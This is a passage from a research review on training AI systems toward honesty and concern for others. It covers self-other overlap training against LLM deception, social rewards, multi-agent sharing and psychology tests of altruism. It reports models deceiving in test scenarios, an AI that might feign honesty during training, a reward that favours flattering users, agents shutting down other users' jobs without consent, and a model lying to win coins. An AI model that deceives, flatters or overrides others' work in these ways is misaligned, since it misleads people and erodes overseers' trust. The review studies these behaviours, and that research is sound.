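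It would help to run a control experiment that trains models on pairs of prompts that differ in some other way, such as naming Bob instead of Alice. A second control could train models directly on honest answers. Carauleanu and colleagues compared their method only with asking the model to be honest.

The trained models' explanations don't suggest much sympathy for Bob. After training, Mistral directed him to the espresso machine and added that the plastic fork was "a decoy to mislead others". In an earlier version of the paper, Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that the model sometimes answered honestly and then seemed to invent a justification.

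### Did the overlap cause the honesty?

To check whether the training had increased overlap throughout the network, the researchers used 52 new pairs of prompts, worded like the main scenario, and averaged the difference in activations over many layers. The difference fell by 27% in Mistral and 47% in CalmeRys. In Gemma, it stayed at 0.527, although Gemma's rate of deception had fallen by more than 90 percentage points.

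Carauleanu and colleagues then measured Gemma's attention layers, which combine information from different words, and found a drop from 11 to 7.67. This evidence is weaker because they did not choose the measure beforehand. The training loss also acts on the output of an attention layer, so some decrease there is expected. The Gemma results therefore provide little support for the idea that broad overlap between self and other makes a model honest.

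The earlier version of the paper adds to this doubt. At a workshop in 2024, Carauleanu and colleagues reported that the method reduced deception in Mistral from 95.2% to 15.9%. In the later version, they reported a reduction from 73.6% to 17.2%. The two versions use different losses. To save computation, the workshop version compared the model's outputs (its scores for possible next words) instead of its internal activations, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs for the two prompts as the loss.

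This could explain the slight difference in rates after training, but not the gap of more than 20 points before training, when neither loss had been applied. Neither version gives a reason for that gap. The researchers may have used different test items or formatted the prompts differently, but in either case the starting rate seems to depend heavily on details of the setup.

In the workshop result, training on outputs alone reduced deception about as much. This training also made internal activations more similar, reducing the measured difference by 56%, so overlap could still be the cause. But making a model give the same answers about itself and Bob trains its behavior fairly directly.

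### New wordings and new games

The researchers next changed the scenario's wording. They renamed Bob to Oliver, replaced "steal" with "want", and asked which room the model would mention rather than which it would recommend. They tested all seven combinations of these changes. They also wrote two new scenarios, a treasure hunt and an escape room, in which Bob again asks for something the model wants for itself. The table shows rates of deception before and after training.

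| Scenario | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-27B | CalmeRys-78B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven rewordings | 56.7% → 12.4% | 98.4% → 9.9% | 100% → 0.8% |
| Treasure hunt | 100% → 99.7% | 100% → 0% | 99.6% → 0% |
| Escape room | 98.8% → 59.2% | 98.8% → 6.6% | 100% → 0.5% |

The two larger models became honest in games they had never trained on, which is the best evidence that they learned more than how to respond to burglars. Mistral hardly changed in the treasure hunt. Even before training, it deceived Bob only 40% of the time when all three wording changes were combined, less often than if it had picked rooms at random. Its answers in the reworded scenarios may therefore be weak evidence of whether it intended to deceive.

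Mistral also generalized differently in the two versions of the paper. In the workshop version, deception fell from 98.4% to 57.8% in the treasure hunt but only from 100% to 94.6% in the escape room. In the later version, it fell more in the escape room, so the game in which deception falls more apparently depends on how the researchers apply the method.

In all of these tests, a rival asks the model where something is, and the model chooses between two rooms. Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that such simplified scenarios may not represent more complex tasks. They suggest testing a wider range of realistic scenarios, including ones where a model has to hide its intentions over a long period.

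### A test with moving agents

Carauleanu and colleagues also tried the method on small reinforcement learning agents. In the paper's experiment, two agents move freely on a plane that contains a goal and a fake goal. Only the blue agent can tell the two goals apart, so the red agent follows it and gets trapped if it reaches the fake goal. A summary on the website of AE Studio, the company where they did the work, instead describes the test as a grid world in which agents tell each other where items are.

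One blue agent earned a reward when the red agent was near the fake goal, and learned to lead it there before going to the real one. Another blue agent earned a reward only for approaching the real goal, and went straight to it. The researchers called these agents deceptive and honest. They then trained the deceptive agent for another 10,000 episodes on its original reward, together with the loss

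L = MSE(A_self, A_other) + MSE(v_current, v_original)

where MSE is the mean squared difference. A_self is the blue agent's activations when the red agent is out of sight, and A_other is its activations when the researchers edit the same observation to put the red agent in view. The last term compares the agent's velocity v with that of the original deceptive agent, to stop the training from ruining its ability to move around.

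The researchers measured deception by counting how often the blue agent moved toward the fake goal while the red agent was in view and the real goal lay in a sufficiently different direction. They repeated the count for many definitions of "toward" and "sufficiently different". In eight runs, the retrained agent behaved much more like the honest agent than the deceptive one, even though it could still earn a reward for trapping the red agent.

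The researchers could also tell the original honest and deceptive agents apart by their average overlap, which was higher in the honest ones. This worked 94% of the time with 100 to 500 episodes per run, and every time with more than 500. They suggest that overlap could help detect deception because it would be hard to fake.

However, overlap in this test is high when the blue agent's activations stay the same whether or not it can see another agent, which has little to do with empathy. An agent can achieve this by ignoring the red agent, which also makes deception impossible, since misleading the red agent requires paying attention to it. The honest agent's reward depended only on its own distance from the goal, so it had no reason to pay attention to the red agent.

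An agent that slowed down to help a lost follower would need to respond when the follower came into view, so its self-other overlap would be low, like a deceptive agent's. The loss would therefore discourage this kind of help as well as deception.

### The sandwich problem

If a hungry person asks an assistant for a sandwich, the assistant should make one for that person, not for itself. To do this, it has to distinguish its own wants from the person's, so training that removes the distinction could make it useless or dangerous. Some critics think the whole proposal fails because of this problem.

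A simplified example shows why the loss could remove the wrong difference. Suppose a model represents each prompt with two numbers. The first is 1 if the model wants a sandwich and −1 if Bob does. The second is how much it matters that whoever wants the sandwich gets it, which is 1 for the model and 0.2 for Bob.

| | Model | Bob | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wants the sandwich | 1 | −1 | (2²)/2 = 2.00 |
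| How much it matters | 1 | 0.2 | (0.8²)/2 = 0.32 |

A designer who wants the model to care about Bob would want to close only the second gap. But the first gap accounts for 86% of the loss, so removing the model's information about who wants the sandwich would lower the loss more. The loss is also symmetric, so reducing the value the model places on its own sandwich to 0.2 would lower the loss as much as raising the value it places on Bob's to 1.

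Carauleanu and colleagues want to remove only unnecessary distinctions between self and other. In the reinforcement learning test, they relied on the velocity term to preserve useful distinctions. Their language-model loss had no such term, though they expect larger experiments to include one. Instead, they limited the damage to useful distinctions by training at a single layer and using prompts specific to one task.

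They also tested whether the language models could tell themselves apart from Bob. In this scenario, the model finds an object in one room of a game show and Bob finds the same kind of object in another. The host asks where Bob thinks the object is. After training, Mistral and Gemma still answered correctly every time, and CalmeRys answered correctly 95.2% of the time.

So the models still distinguished themselves from Bob to some extent. But the prompt mentions where Bob saw the object, so a model can answer by finding the right sentence. The question is also about what Bob believes, while the sandwich problem is about acting on what someone else wants. A better test would ask a model to get something for a person when the model had a different goal of its own.

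Because the loss is symmetric, a model could also satisfy it by misleading both itself and Bob. Carauleanu and colleagues consider this possibility of self-deception, but argue that believing false statements would probably hurt the model's performance. They also worry that a model might become incoherent on the training prompts without changing elsewhere. They suggest adding rephrased and translated pairs so that the model can't satisfy the loss by adjusting to a particular wording.

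### Honesty without concern

When the model tells Bob where the espresso machine is, it gives up something it supposedly wants and gets nothing in return. This is prosocial behavior toward Bob, but Bob is a burglar. A model that cared about people might refuse to tell him anything. The scenario lets the model choose only between two rooms, so it has no chance to show concern for the owner of the house.

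A person can also be strictly honest without caring about anyone, or lie out of kindness to protect someone. So the experiments don't show whether overlap training would lead a model to feed a hungry partner, as Yoshida and Man's coupled agents learned to do.

Carauleanu and colleagues present the method mainly as a way to reduce deception. They also propose increasing the overlap between a model's representations of its own preferences and the user's, which might come closer to concern. They warn that this would require care in tasks where the two must stay distinct. A model that assumed the user shared its preferences could repeat the mistake of the agent that kept bringing apples to someone who wanted to rest.

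### Would the overlap last?

A deceptive AI could give honest answers during training without changing its goals. Supporters of overlap training see an advantage in changing a model's representations instead of rewarding what it says. Carauleanu and colleagues argue that weakening the distinction between self and other could make deceptive representations harder to maintain. They also suggest that larger models reason more coherently, so honesty learned in one context might spread to others.

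Critics reply that a highly capable AI would know that it is not the person it is talking to. Once it could reflect on its values, it might keep the habits that overlap training gave it, or it might decide to undo them. This is a reason not to expect the effects of overlap training to be permanent, but the same problem applies to other training methods.

One defense of self-other overlap is that an AI that values its own survival might come to value other people's survival too, and would then avoid building successors that lacked this concern. But this requires the overlap to extend to the AI's goals, and a similar response to a few prompts about stealing doesn't show that it does.

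Further training is a more immediate threat. Developers often train language models with rewards, and if deceiving people earned higher rewards, gradient descent could make the representations of self and other diverge again. The experiment with moving agents addresses this only partly. The blue agent stayed honest while it could still earn a reward for deception, but the researchers kept applying the overlap loss throughout.

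### Follow-up work

In October 2026, WynnWillow asked on the forum LessWrong whether there had been significant work on the idea since mid-2024 (*WynnWillow's Shortform*, 2026). A reply listed several publications from the same line of research, including a March 2025 post about reducing deception at scale and an August 2026 post about inducing overlap through supervised fine-tuning. According to its title, the August post found less deception at scale but uneven generalization, the same pattern as in 2024. The list, which was compiled quickly, includes no independent replication.

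Also in August 2026, Kuhn and colleagues criticized the method as "primarily intuition-driven". They accept that it can produce behavior that looks aligned, but point out that it depends on correctly identifying where a network represents itself and others. Training on the burglar prompts relies on the assumption that "you" picks out the model's representation of itself. It might pick out only a character in a story, in which case the training would make the model's representations of two fictional thieves more similar.

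Carauleanu and colleagues suggest using the markers that separate the assistant's text from the user's to represent self and other. This would tie the training more closely to the role a model plays in practice. Kuhn's system, described earlier, needs no such labels. Kuhn and his coauthors hope eventually to combine the system's policy with the policies of the agents it finds, but they have not yet built this part.

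### Overlap that develops without a special loss

In *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, Wyrick (2025) asked whether small networks could develop self-other overlap without a loss that directly optimizes for it. The networks learned Frog and Toad, a simple game designed to encourage cooperation. Wyrick then looked for a pattern like that of mirror neurons, in which the same units are active for self and other, and measured its strength and consistency with an index that compared activations across matched situations.

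The pattern appeared when the network was a suitable size and the game linked the two characters' fates. Wyrick attributes the effect of size to what he calls neural economy. A network with too much capacity can memorize each situation separately, while a smaller one has to reuse the same units for itself and the other character. Uncertainty about which character is in distress should also encourage this reuse. Wyrick compares this to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose fair rules because they don't know what position they will occupy.

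At least in a very small game, these results fit Millidge's argument that efficient networks will represent self and other in similar ways. Large language models have far more capacity, so they may be under less pressure to do so.

Wyrick also reports that the shared units supported cooperative behavior, and distinguishes a circuit for self-preservation from circuits for helping. But the networks were trained to reproduce given answers (supervised learning), not to pursue rewards. If the answers already included helping, the networks would have learned to help whether or not they developed shared units.

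## Social rewards in language-model training

Agents in Cleanup start with random weights and have to discover that cleaning the river makes apples grow. By the time a language model is rewarded for cooperating, it has already learned to predict the next word across a huge body of human writing and can explain why cheating a partner is unfair. A simple social reward might therefore select behavior the model already has rather than create new behavior.

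Selecting a character that a language model can already play takes little information. If the model can play 1,024 characters, good and bad, ten yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Describing that character to a learner with no training on text would take far more information.

### What models bring from text

It isn't obvious how cooperative the starting models are. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of small open models at three stages: after training on text alone, after fine-tuning on example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played 200 rounds of several social dilemmas. In one, each of three players could give up some of its own payoff to benefit the other two. The table shows how often players did so when they could see the last 40 rounds.

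| Benefit to others, relative to the giver's cost | Text only | Fine-tuned on examples | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 times | 54% | 16% | 12% |
| 1.1 times | 54% | 13% | 9% |

The text-only models gave about half the time, even when giving did hardly any good, so they may not have been responding to the game at all. The drop in giving after later training therefore may not mean that training destroyed a generous disposition. In most of the other dilemmas, too, models from the later stages responded more strongly to the payoffs.

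The trained models also cooperated less when they were shown more history. When the history grew from two rounds to forty, cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point in the text-only models, 8 in the fine-tuned ones and 11 after further training.

Larger models vary widely in how often they cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma reported in *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it could see one past round and 25% when it could see eighty. Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated, regardless of how many past rounds it could see. Yet *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) found that the same Llama model rarely cooperated with any type of opponent in a prisoner's dilemma about green production. So a model can have several dispositions at once, and the wording of the game helps determine which one appears.

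### Rewards for duty and for total payoff

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) turned two moral theories into one-line rewards and used these to train Gemma2-2b, a model with about two billion parameters, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

The duty-based reward enforces one norm, which is not to defect against a partner who has just cooperated:

u_i = −ξ if i defects after j cooperated on the previous move, and 0 otherwise

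where ξ is the size of the penalty. The utilitarian reward is the joint payoff:

u_i = r_i + r_j

This is benevolence with w = 1. The duty-based reward ignores payoffs. A model can avoid every penalty by always cooperating or by copying its partner's last move, so the reward doesn't determine how the model treats a defector. The penalty can also be added to the game's own payoff. In the earlier payoff table, defecting gains a player at most 2 points in a round, so a penalty above 2 would remove the immediate incentive to betray a cooperator.

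Tennant and colleagues also trained the model to play selfishly by rewarding it with the game's payoffs, then switched to a moral reward. The model unlearned the selfish strategy. The selfish reward is as short as the moral ones, and the model could learn to follow either, which fits the idea that short rewards select among existing behaviors. The result also suggests that a later selfish reward could undo the moral training.

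The researchers then tried the trained models on four other two-player games. Some of the moral strategies carried over, but the utilitarian model cooperated even where that lowered the joint payoff, which it had been trained to raise. A model can't learn to recognize such cases from the prisoner's dilemma, because with payoffs like those in the earlier table, cooperating always raises the joint payoff. In that game, a model that always cooperates therefore earns as much as one that works out which action is best for both players.

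*MoralReason* (2025) criticizes the evidence for transfer on other grounds. It argues that the long training and the similarity between the training and test games make it hard to show that the model learned a general moral framework.

### Training language models against one another

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, asked whether the cooperative habits that models bring from earlier training survive ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained models from several families to maximize their own payoffs in three two-player dilemmas. For the prisoner's dilemma, they removed the game's name and called the moves A and B so that models could not just recall the textbook answer. At first, all the models earned more than they would have through mutual defection, but they all ended up playing greedily.

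Their most elaborate game, Trust-and-Split, has two players divide ten coins. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. After exchanging messages, both say how many coins they want. If the requests total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to the requests. If the players always let the one who values the coins more take all ten, each averages (100 + 0)/2 = 50 per round. If both always ask for all ten, each gets five and averages (50 + 5)/2 = 27.5.

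Models trained on their own payoffs reached exactly 27.5. They reported their hands to each other truthfully but still asked for all the coins.

Piche and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to reward each player for the sum of both payoffs, as in Tennant's utilitarian reward. The other, Advantage Alignment, changes how much the learning algorithm reinforces each action:

A_self(t) + βγ · A_other(t) · Σ γ^(t−k) · A_self(k), summed over earlier steps k

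Here A is the advantage, or how much better a player did than a baseline, and β sets the strength of the social term. If things have gone well for the agent so far, the sum is positive and the algorithm reinforces actions that help the partner. If they have gone badly, the sum is negative and the algorithm discourages those actions. The result resembles the Reciprocators described earlier.

The table shows average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split, for a model called Qwen-2.5-7B trained eight times with each method.

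| Training | Against a copy | Against a greedy player | What the greedy player earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of payoffs | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The summed reward worked almost perfectly when the model played with copies of itself and very badly when it played against a greedy player. What the model had learned about exploitation from text evidently did not protect it, since the reward gave it no incentive to resist.

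Advantage Alignment protected its players from exploitation, but they missed some of the gains from cooperation. When Piche and colleagues trained a new selfish model against a fixed Advantage Alignment player, the new model learned to cooperate because cooperating earned it the most. But Advantage Alignment players also exploited unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 while the cooperators earned 37.1, so their cooperation is conditional. The method is also unstable. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with Olmo 3, a model from another family, broke down and produced malformed text.

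GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model with no such training, did worse. Piche and colleagues set it to reason only briefly and trained the small Qwen model to play against it. The small model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this.

### Rewarding a simulated user's feelings

Instead of payoffs in a game, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, rewarded a model for how a conversation left someone feeling. The someone was a simulated user, played by the language model DeepSeek-V3. Each user had a personality, a troubling situation and a hidden intention, such as wanting to be listened to. The reward took four steps to compute:

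1. The model in training replies to the user.
2. The simulator works out what the reply was meant to convey, whether it serves the hidden intention, and how this user would feel about it.
3. The simulator raises or lowers the user's emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, by up to 10 points and writes the user's next message.
4. When the conversation ends, the model's reward is the final score divided by 100.

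In the terms used for grid agents, this is benevolence with all the weight on the other party. Wang and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-7B on 500 scenarios. The table compares the best version with the original model and with Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models at the time.

| | Before training | After training | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average final emotion score | 13.3 | 79.2 | 82.4 |
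| Conversations reaching the top score | 2% | 42% | 55% |
| Conversations ending below 10 | 76% | 9% | 4% |
| Average score in everyday chat | 37.8 | 62.1 | 83.3 |

The model's mathematical ability barely changed, falling from 77.8 to 76.6 on a standard test. DeepSeek-V3 simulated the users in both training and testing, so part of the gain may come from learning which responses DeepSeek-V3 rates highly. The trained model's score dropped to 59.6 with a stricter simulated user that revealed less.

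The best version wrote out its thoughts before each reply. Models trained without this step tended to settle on generic reassurance, such as "I'm here for you". During training, praise and expressions of deep empathy became much more common, while advice stayed rare. Wang and colleagues see this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy, and point out that the model did not raise its score merely by writing longer replies. But they acknowledge that the default simulated user could respond well to general encouragement that missed what the user wanted.

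The hidden intentions make this worse. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the user wants to hear that they did nothing wrong, and the model earns more reward by agreeing, whether or not that is true. In another 66, the user wants a critical analysis of what went wrong, so the reward favors giving users what they want, which isn't always flattery.

Models trained with the stricter user simulator scored 66.4 with the thinking step and 19.8 without it. They did worse than the others, even when tested on strict users. Wang and colleagues suggest that a reserved user gives a weak model too little feedback to learn from.

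*Probing Adversarial Robustness of RL-Trained Empathetic Agents* (S K, 2026) introduced a benchmark with users who gaslight the model, escalate, or press for unconditional validation. It scores how well a model tracks a user's emotions separately from how well it improves them, so it can reveal a model that soothes people without understanding them.

### Agents that serve different people

Most deployed agents have had no special training in social dilemmas, and they increasingly share resources with agents that work for someone else. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared giving each user their own agent with having a single coordinator serve everyone. They tested five recent models in 77 scenarios where the agents shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for merging code.

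In the computing scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers had more work than the budget allowed. A Claude Opus 5 coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they couldn't. The corresponding results for Claude Sonnet 5 were 32%, 12% and 2%.

Some of this looks like disregard for others. GPT and Qwen agents shut down or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run and Opus 5 never did. But runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, probably because agents that didn't interfere also let low-value work keep running.

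Much of the failure had little to do with selfishness. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Adding a leader with no jobs of its own improved results at every team size. In the group orders and bookings, one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. At least 94% of the time, the request was sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in view when ordering in only 47% to 67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 attempts with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. The order then matched the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in reruns without the rule.

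In the clinic, three added instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. One told agents not to offer urgent patients alternatives in place of a same-day appointment. A social reward might eventually teach the same habits, but an agent that already values a patient's welfare would still need to know that it is responsible for booking the appointment.

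Competition between strategies can favor selfish ones. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated cultural evolution with strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over and welfare collapsed in all three dilemmas tested. In groups of four, selection between groups partly rescued cooperation in two of the dilemmas. The study leaves open whether training models toward prosocial outcomes would change these results.

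### A one-line reward and a written statement of values

Some developers train models on a written statement of values instead of a formula. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles, and an AI judge then uses such principles to compare answers and supply a reward. Such a statement can run to many pages, while Tennant's rewards fit on one line. This difference in length doesn't account for what each method draws from other sources, so it doesn't by itself make the one-line reward much better evidence for a compact generator of values.

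| Method | What designers specify | What supplies the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion in grid games | A formula with two weights | Experience in the game |
| Tennant and colleagues | A one-line formula | Human text, then experience in the game |
| RLVER | Personalities, intentions and long instructions for the simulator | Human text, read by both the model and the simulator |
| Written values | Principles, often with reasons | Human text, read by both the model and the judge |

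A model that acquires kindness by reading has learned from text written by people with social drives. Its kindness therefore isn't evidence that a few drives would have produced kindness without such examples, even though the compact-generator hypothesis allows for rich experience and reading is a kind of experience. The shortest specification would be a judge instructed to reward kindness, but it would work only because the judge had already learned what kindness was.

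A long statement of values doesn't show that human values need a long description either, because much of it may be redundant for a model that already understands the words. Developers could test for this redundancy by training copies of one model on statements of different lengths and comparing how the copies behave in situations that none of the statements mention. Testing the hypothesis itself would require a learner that had not read about morality, and almost any large collection of human writing includes some discussion of it.

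Failures are easier to interpret. The training data for Tennant's utilitarian model presumably included text about maximizing total welfare, but the model still learned something closer to "cooperate" because its reward formula, applied to only one game, fit both ideas equally well. Training on a second game in which cooperating hurts both players could have distinguished the two ideas. A sentence of explanation could also have done so, if the model had learned to act on it.

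## Telling conditional cooperation from concern for others

Two agents can behave identically throughout training, both feeding a hungry partner, when one does it because the partner will return the favor and the other because the partner is hungry. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the situation so that the two motives lead to different actions. Psychologists have worked on this problem in people for decades, and many of their methods carry over to machines.

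### Definitions

Conditional cooperation is cooperation that lasts only while it benefits the agent, for example by earning help in return or avoiding punishment. An agent with concern for others helps for their sake, even without a return. Suppose that, in the task's own payoffs, helping takes c from an agent, gives the other a benefit b, and earns the agent an expected return R. A conditional cooperator helps when R > c. An agent that puts weight w on the other's benefit helps when R + w·b > c. If R falls to zero, the conditional cooperator stops helping, but the agent with concern for others continues as long as w·b > c.

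This rule describes only behavior, so "for the other's sake" needs a separate definition. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, define altruism as motivation whose ultimate goal is to increase another's welfare. An ultimate goal is an end in itself, while an instrumental goal is a means to something else. People drop an instrumental goal when they can get what they want without it. In Batson and Shaw's example, Suzie is unusually attentive one morning to her well-off colleague Frank, who wonders whether she likes him or just wants him to take her to a concert. Over lunch, she gets two tickets from her father. She then walks past Frank to invite John, which tells Frank that she was after the concert.

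Helping can be altruistic in this sense even if the helper benefits, as long as the benefit is a side effect and not the goal.

### Is every reward-maximizing agent selfish?

One objection is that an agent trained on rewards cannot show concern for others, because it does whatever raises its own reward and so obtains even the term w·b for itself. Nineteenth-century philosophers made a similar argument about people, that anyone who wants to help others is pleased to succeed and therefore helps for the pleasure. Batson and Shaw answer that pleasure can follow from reaching a goal without being the goal.

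For artificial agents, the objection confuses three things:

1. **The reward signal** is the number that the learning algorithm uses to adjust the agent. It always belongs to the agent, whatever the agent does, so it can't show that the agent is selfish.
2. **What the signal refers to** is whatever determines that number, such as the apples the agent eats, the apples its partner eats, or the look on its partner's face.
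3. **What the trained policy pursues** is the outcome that the agent's choices tend to bring about, including in new situations.

Suppose a care robot earns a reward whenever its camera detects a smile on a patient's face, and it learns to bring lunch at noon. The reward is for smiles, but the robot may have learned to pursue the patient's health, to pursue smiles, or just to carry a tray at noon. If the patient feels sick one day, a robot that pursues health will hold back the lunch, one that pursues smiles will try something else to cheer the patient up, and one that acts from habit will deliver the tray anyway.

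An agent could also learn to pursue the signal itself, and the objection would then be correct about that agent. But training an agent with rewards doesn't by itself mean that it pursues the signal.

The origin of a desire may still matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, the philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz distinguish between what a desire is for and how an organism acquired it. If someone comes to care about others because doing so brought rewards, Piccinini and Schulz count the desire as altruistic, but only "non-classically" so. By this standard, reinforcement learning could produce at most non-classical altruists.

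The encyclopedia also describes helping that has no goal. People may repeat an action because it was rewarded in the past, even where it no longer is. Many grid-game agents may help in this way, since their policies only map observations to actions. Under Batson and Shaw's definitions, such an agent would be neither altruistic nor egoistic.

### Batson's easy-escape experiments

The psychologist Daniel Batson argued that feeling empathy for someone produces an altruistic desire to help. A rival explanation is that seeing someone suffer is unpleasant, and people help to relieve their own distress. To distinguish between these explanations, Batson gave people another way to relieve that distress.

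In a 1981 experiment, students watched a recording that they believed was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random intervals. Elaine was working with the researchers. She said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked each student whether they would take her place.

The researchers varied two things. Some students could leave if they refused, while others would have to watch eight more rounds of shocks. Some read a questionnaire suggesting that Elaine shared their values and interests, which tends to increase empathy, while others read one suggesting the opposite. The two explanations predict different rates of helping:

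| Explanation | Low empathy, easy escape | Low empathy, hard escape | High empathy, easy escape | High empathy, hard escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relieving one's own distress | Low | High | Low | High |
| Altruism caused by empathy | Low | High | High | High |

The results matched the second row. Further experiments varied the kind of need and the means of escape, and found the same pattern. The exception was a version in which the researchers described the shocks as clearly painful, and even students who felt empathy tended to leave if they could. This is compatible with altruism, because a strong desire to avoid pain can outweigh a real desire to help.

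Critics replied that leaving the room might not bring relief. Someone who walked away from their own mother in distress would expect to keep thinking about her, so helping might be the only way to feel better. *Altruism or psychological escape?* (Stocks, Lishner and Decker, 2009) tested this by varying how easily people expected to put the victim out of mind. In two experiments, people who felt empathy helped more even when they expected to forget the victim easily.

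Another selfish explanation for helping is fear of disapproval. In a 1986 study, students read notes from Janet, a lonely newcomer, and could offer to spend time with her. For some students, sealed envelopes ensured that nobody would learn if they refused, and Janet would never know they had been asked. Students who felt more empathy offered more time whether or not others would know.

The encyclopedia points out that envelopes would not hide a person's choice from God, so fear of divine punishment could still explain the results. A language model that suspects that its developers read every transcript presents the same difficulty. Batson's experiments also do not rule out a desire to follow a social norm, which is neither selfish nor altruistic. For example, the duty-based reward of Tennant and colleagues trains a model to follow a norm against betraying cooperators.

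Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997) argued instead that helping comes from a sense of oneness with the other person. They asked participants to choose which of several pairs of increasingly overlapping circles represented the relationship, and to rate how far they would use the word "we". Oneness would make helping self-interested if helpers literally took the other person to be themselves, as when a 30-year-old saves for her own retirement, but people can feel close to someone without making that mistake. Batson and colleagues found that empathy still predicted helping after they corrected what they saw as flaws in the method.

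This dispute also matters for self-other overlap training. If training erased a language model's distinction between itself and Bob, the result could not be concern for Bob, because concern requires treating him as someone else.

### Why rats free their cagemates

Rats also help one another, and researchers disagree about why. In the usual experiment, one rat is trapped in a narrow tube called a restrainer, and a free rat can open the door from outside. *Animal empathy reconsidered* discusses a test case, adapted from one such experiment, in which a hungry rat frees its cagemate before going for chocolate and then shares it. The free rat might feel empathy, or it might just want company.

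Several results are evidence against the idea that rats help others mainly for company. *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* reports that rats repeatedly free cagemates even when they cannot make contact afterward. They also open a door for a rat in a pool of water, but not when the pool is dry. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a review of rescue behavior, describes a version in which rats opened the door even though it led from the pool to a separate dry chamber and they had no chance to meet the rat they had rescued.

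In the anxiolytic study, rats received midazolam, a drug that reduces anxiety. The treated rats still opened a restrainer to get chocolate but failed to free a trapped cagemate. If rats freed cagemates mainly for company, the drug should not have stopped them. *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)* suggests that the drug may have reduced their sympathy.

But the drug result also fits the idea that rats help to relieve their own distress, since a calm rat has none to relieve. None of these controls gave the free rat an easy way to stop noticing the trapped one, an option that Batson's design added. The rat experiments therefore give good evidence that another's distress matters to the helper, but much weaker evidence that the helper acts for the other's sake.

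Habit is another possible explanation. The same review of rescue behavior reports that rats that had freed cagemates went on to open empty restrainers just as often and as quickly. In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019) found that rats opened the door more often and sooner when the restrainer held a cagemate than when it was empty. They tested the empty restrainer before the rats had made any rescues, so both results could be correct. Rats may first open the door because of the cagemate, and later because they are used to opening it.

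### Six tests for artificial agents

These experiments suggest comparing three kinds of agent. A reciprocator helps in order to get something back, a distress-avoider helps because doing so ends an unpleasant signal, and a concerned agent helps because it values the other's welfare.

In the example below, helping costs 3 points and gives the other 10. The reciprocator expects future favors worth 6. The distress-avoider loses 5 points if it goes on perceiving the other's distress, and would have to pay 8 to stop perceiving it. The concerned agent counts each point of the other's benefit as half a point of its own, so it values helping at 5. All three therefore help, and nothing in their behavior distinguishes them. Each test changes one feature of the situation:

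| Test | Reciprocator | Distress-avoider | Concerned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final round | Stops, because no favors can follow | Helps | Helps |
| No observers | Stops if the favors depended on its reputation | Helps | Helps |
| Powerless partner | Stops, unless others would reward it | Helps | Helps |
| Rising cost of helping | Stops above 6 | Stops above 5 | Stops above 5 |
| Cheap way to stop perceiving distress (1 point) | Helps | Stops perceiving it | Helps |
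| Need never seen in training | Helps if it expects a return | Helps if the need triggers the unpleasant signal | Helps if it understands the need |

No single test is enough to identify concern for others. In a final round where the agent can easily stop perceiving the other's distress, only the concerned agent helps. Varying how much the agent must give up to help is more useful if researchers also vary how much the other benefits. When the other's benefit doubles to 20, the concerned agent will give up as much as 10, while the reciprocator still stops at 6 unless it expects a larger favor in return. The distress-avoider's limit changes only if the other's distress also becomes more noticeable.

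An agent that cares about others might still fail these tests because it doesn't recognize an unfamiliar need, so researchers should first check that it can predict what would make the other better off. An agent without that concern can pass if it acts from habit, or if it doesn't know which round is the last and so has no reason to change its behavior. A useful control, as with the empty restrainers, is to remove the need and see whether the helping stops.

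Some agents described earlier have already been through some of these tests. The language models trained with Advantage Alignment exploited partners that always cooperated, as a reciprocator does when a partner won't retaliate. Yoshida and Man's coupled agents fed a partner that could never help them in return, so they were not acting as reciprocators in that task. But they had no way to stop perceiving the partner's energy, so the experiment can't show whether they were avoiding their own distress or were concerned for the partner.

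### Learned reciprocity

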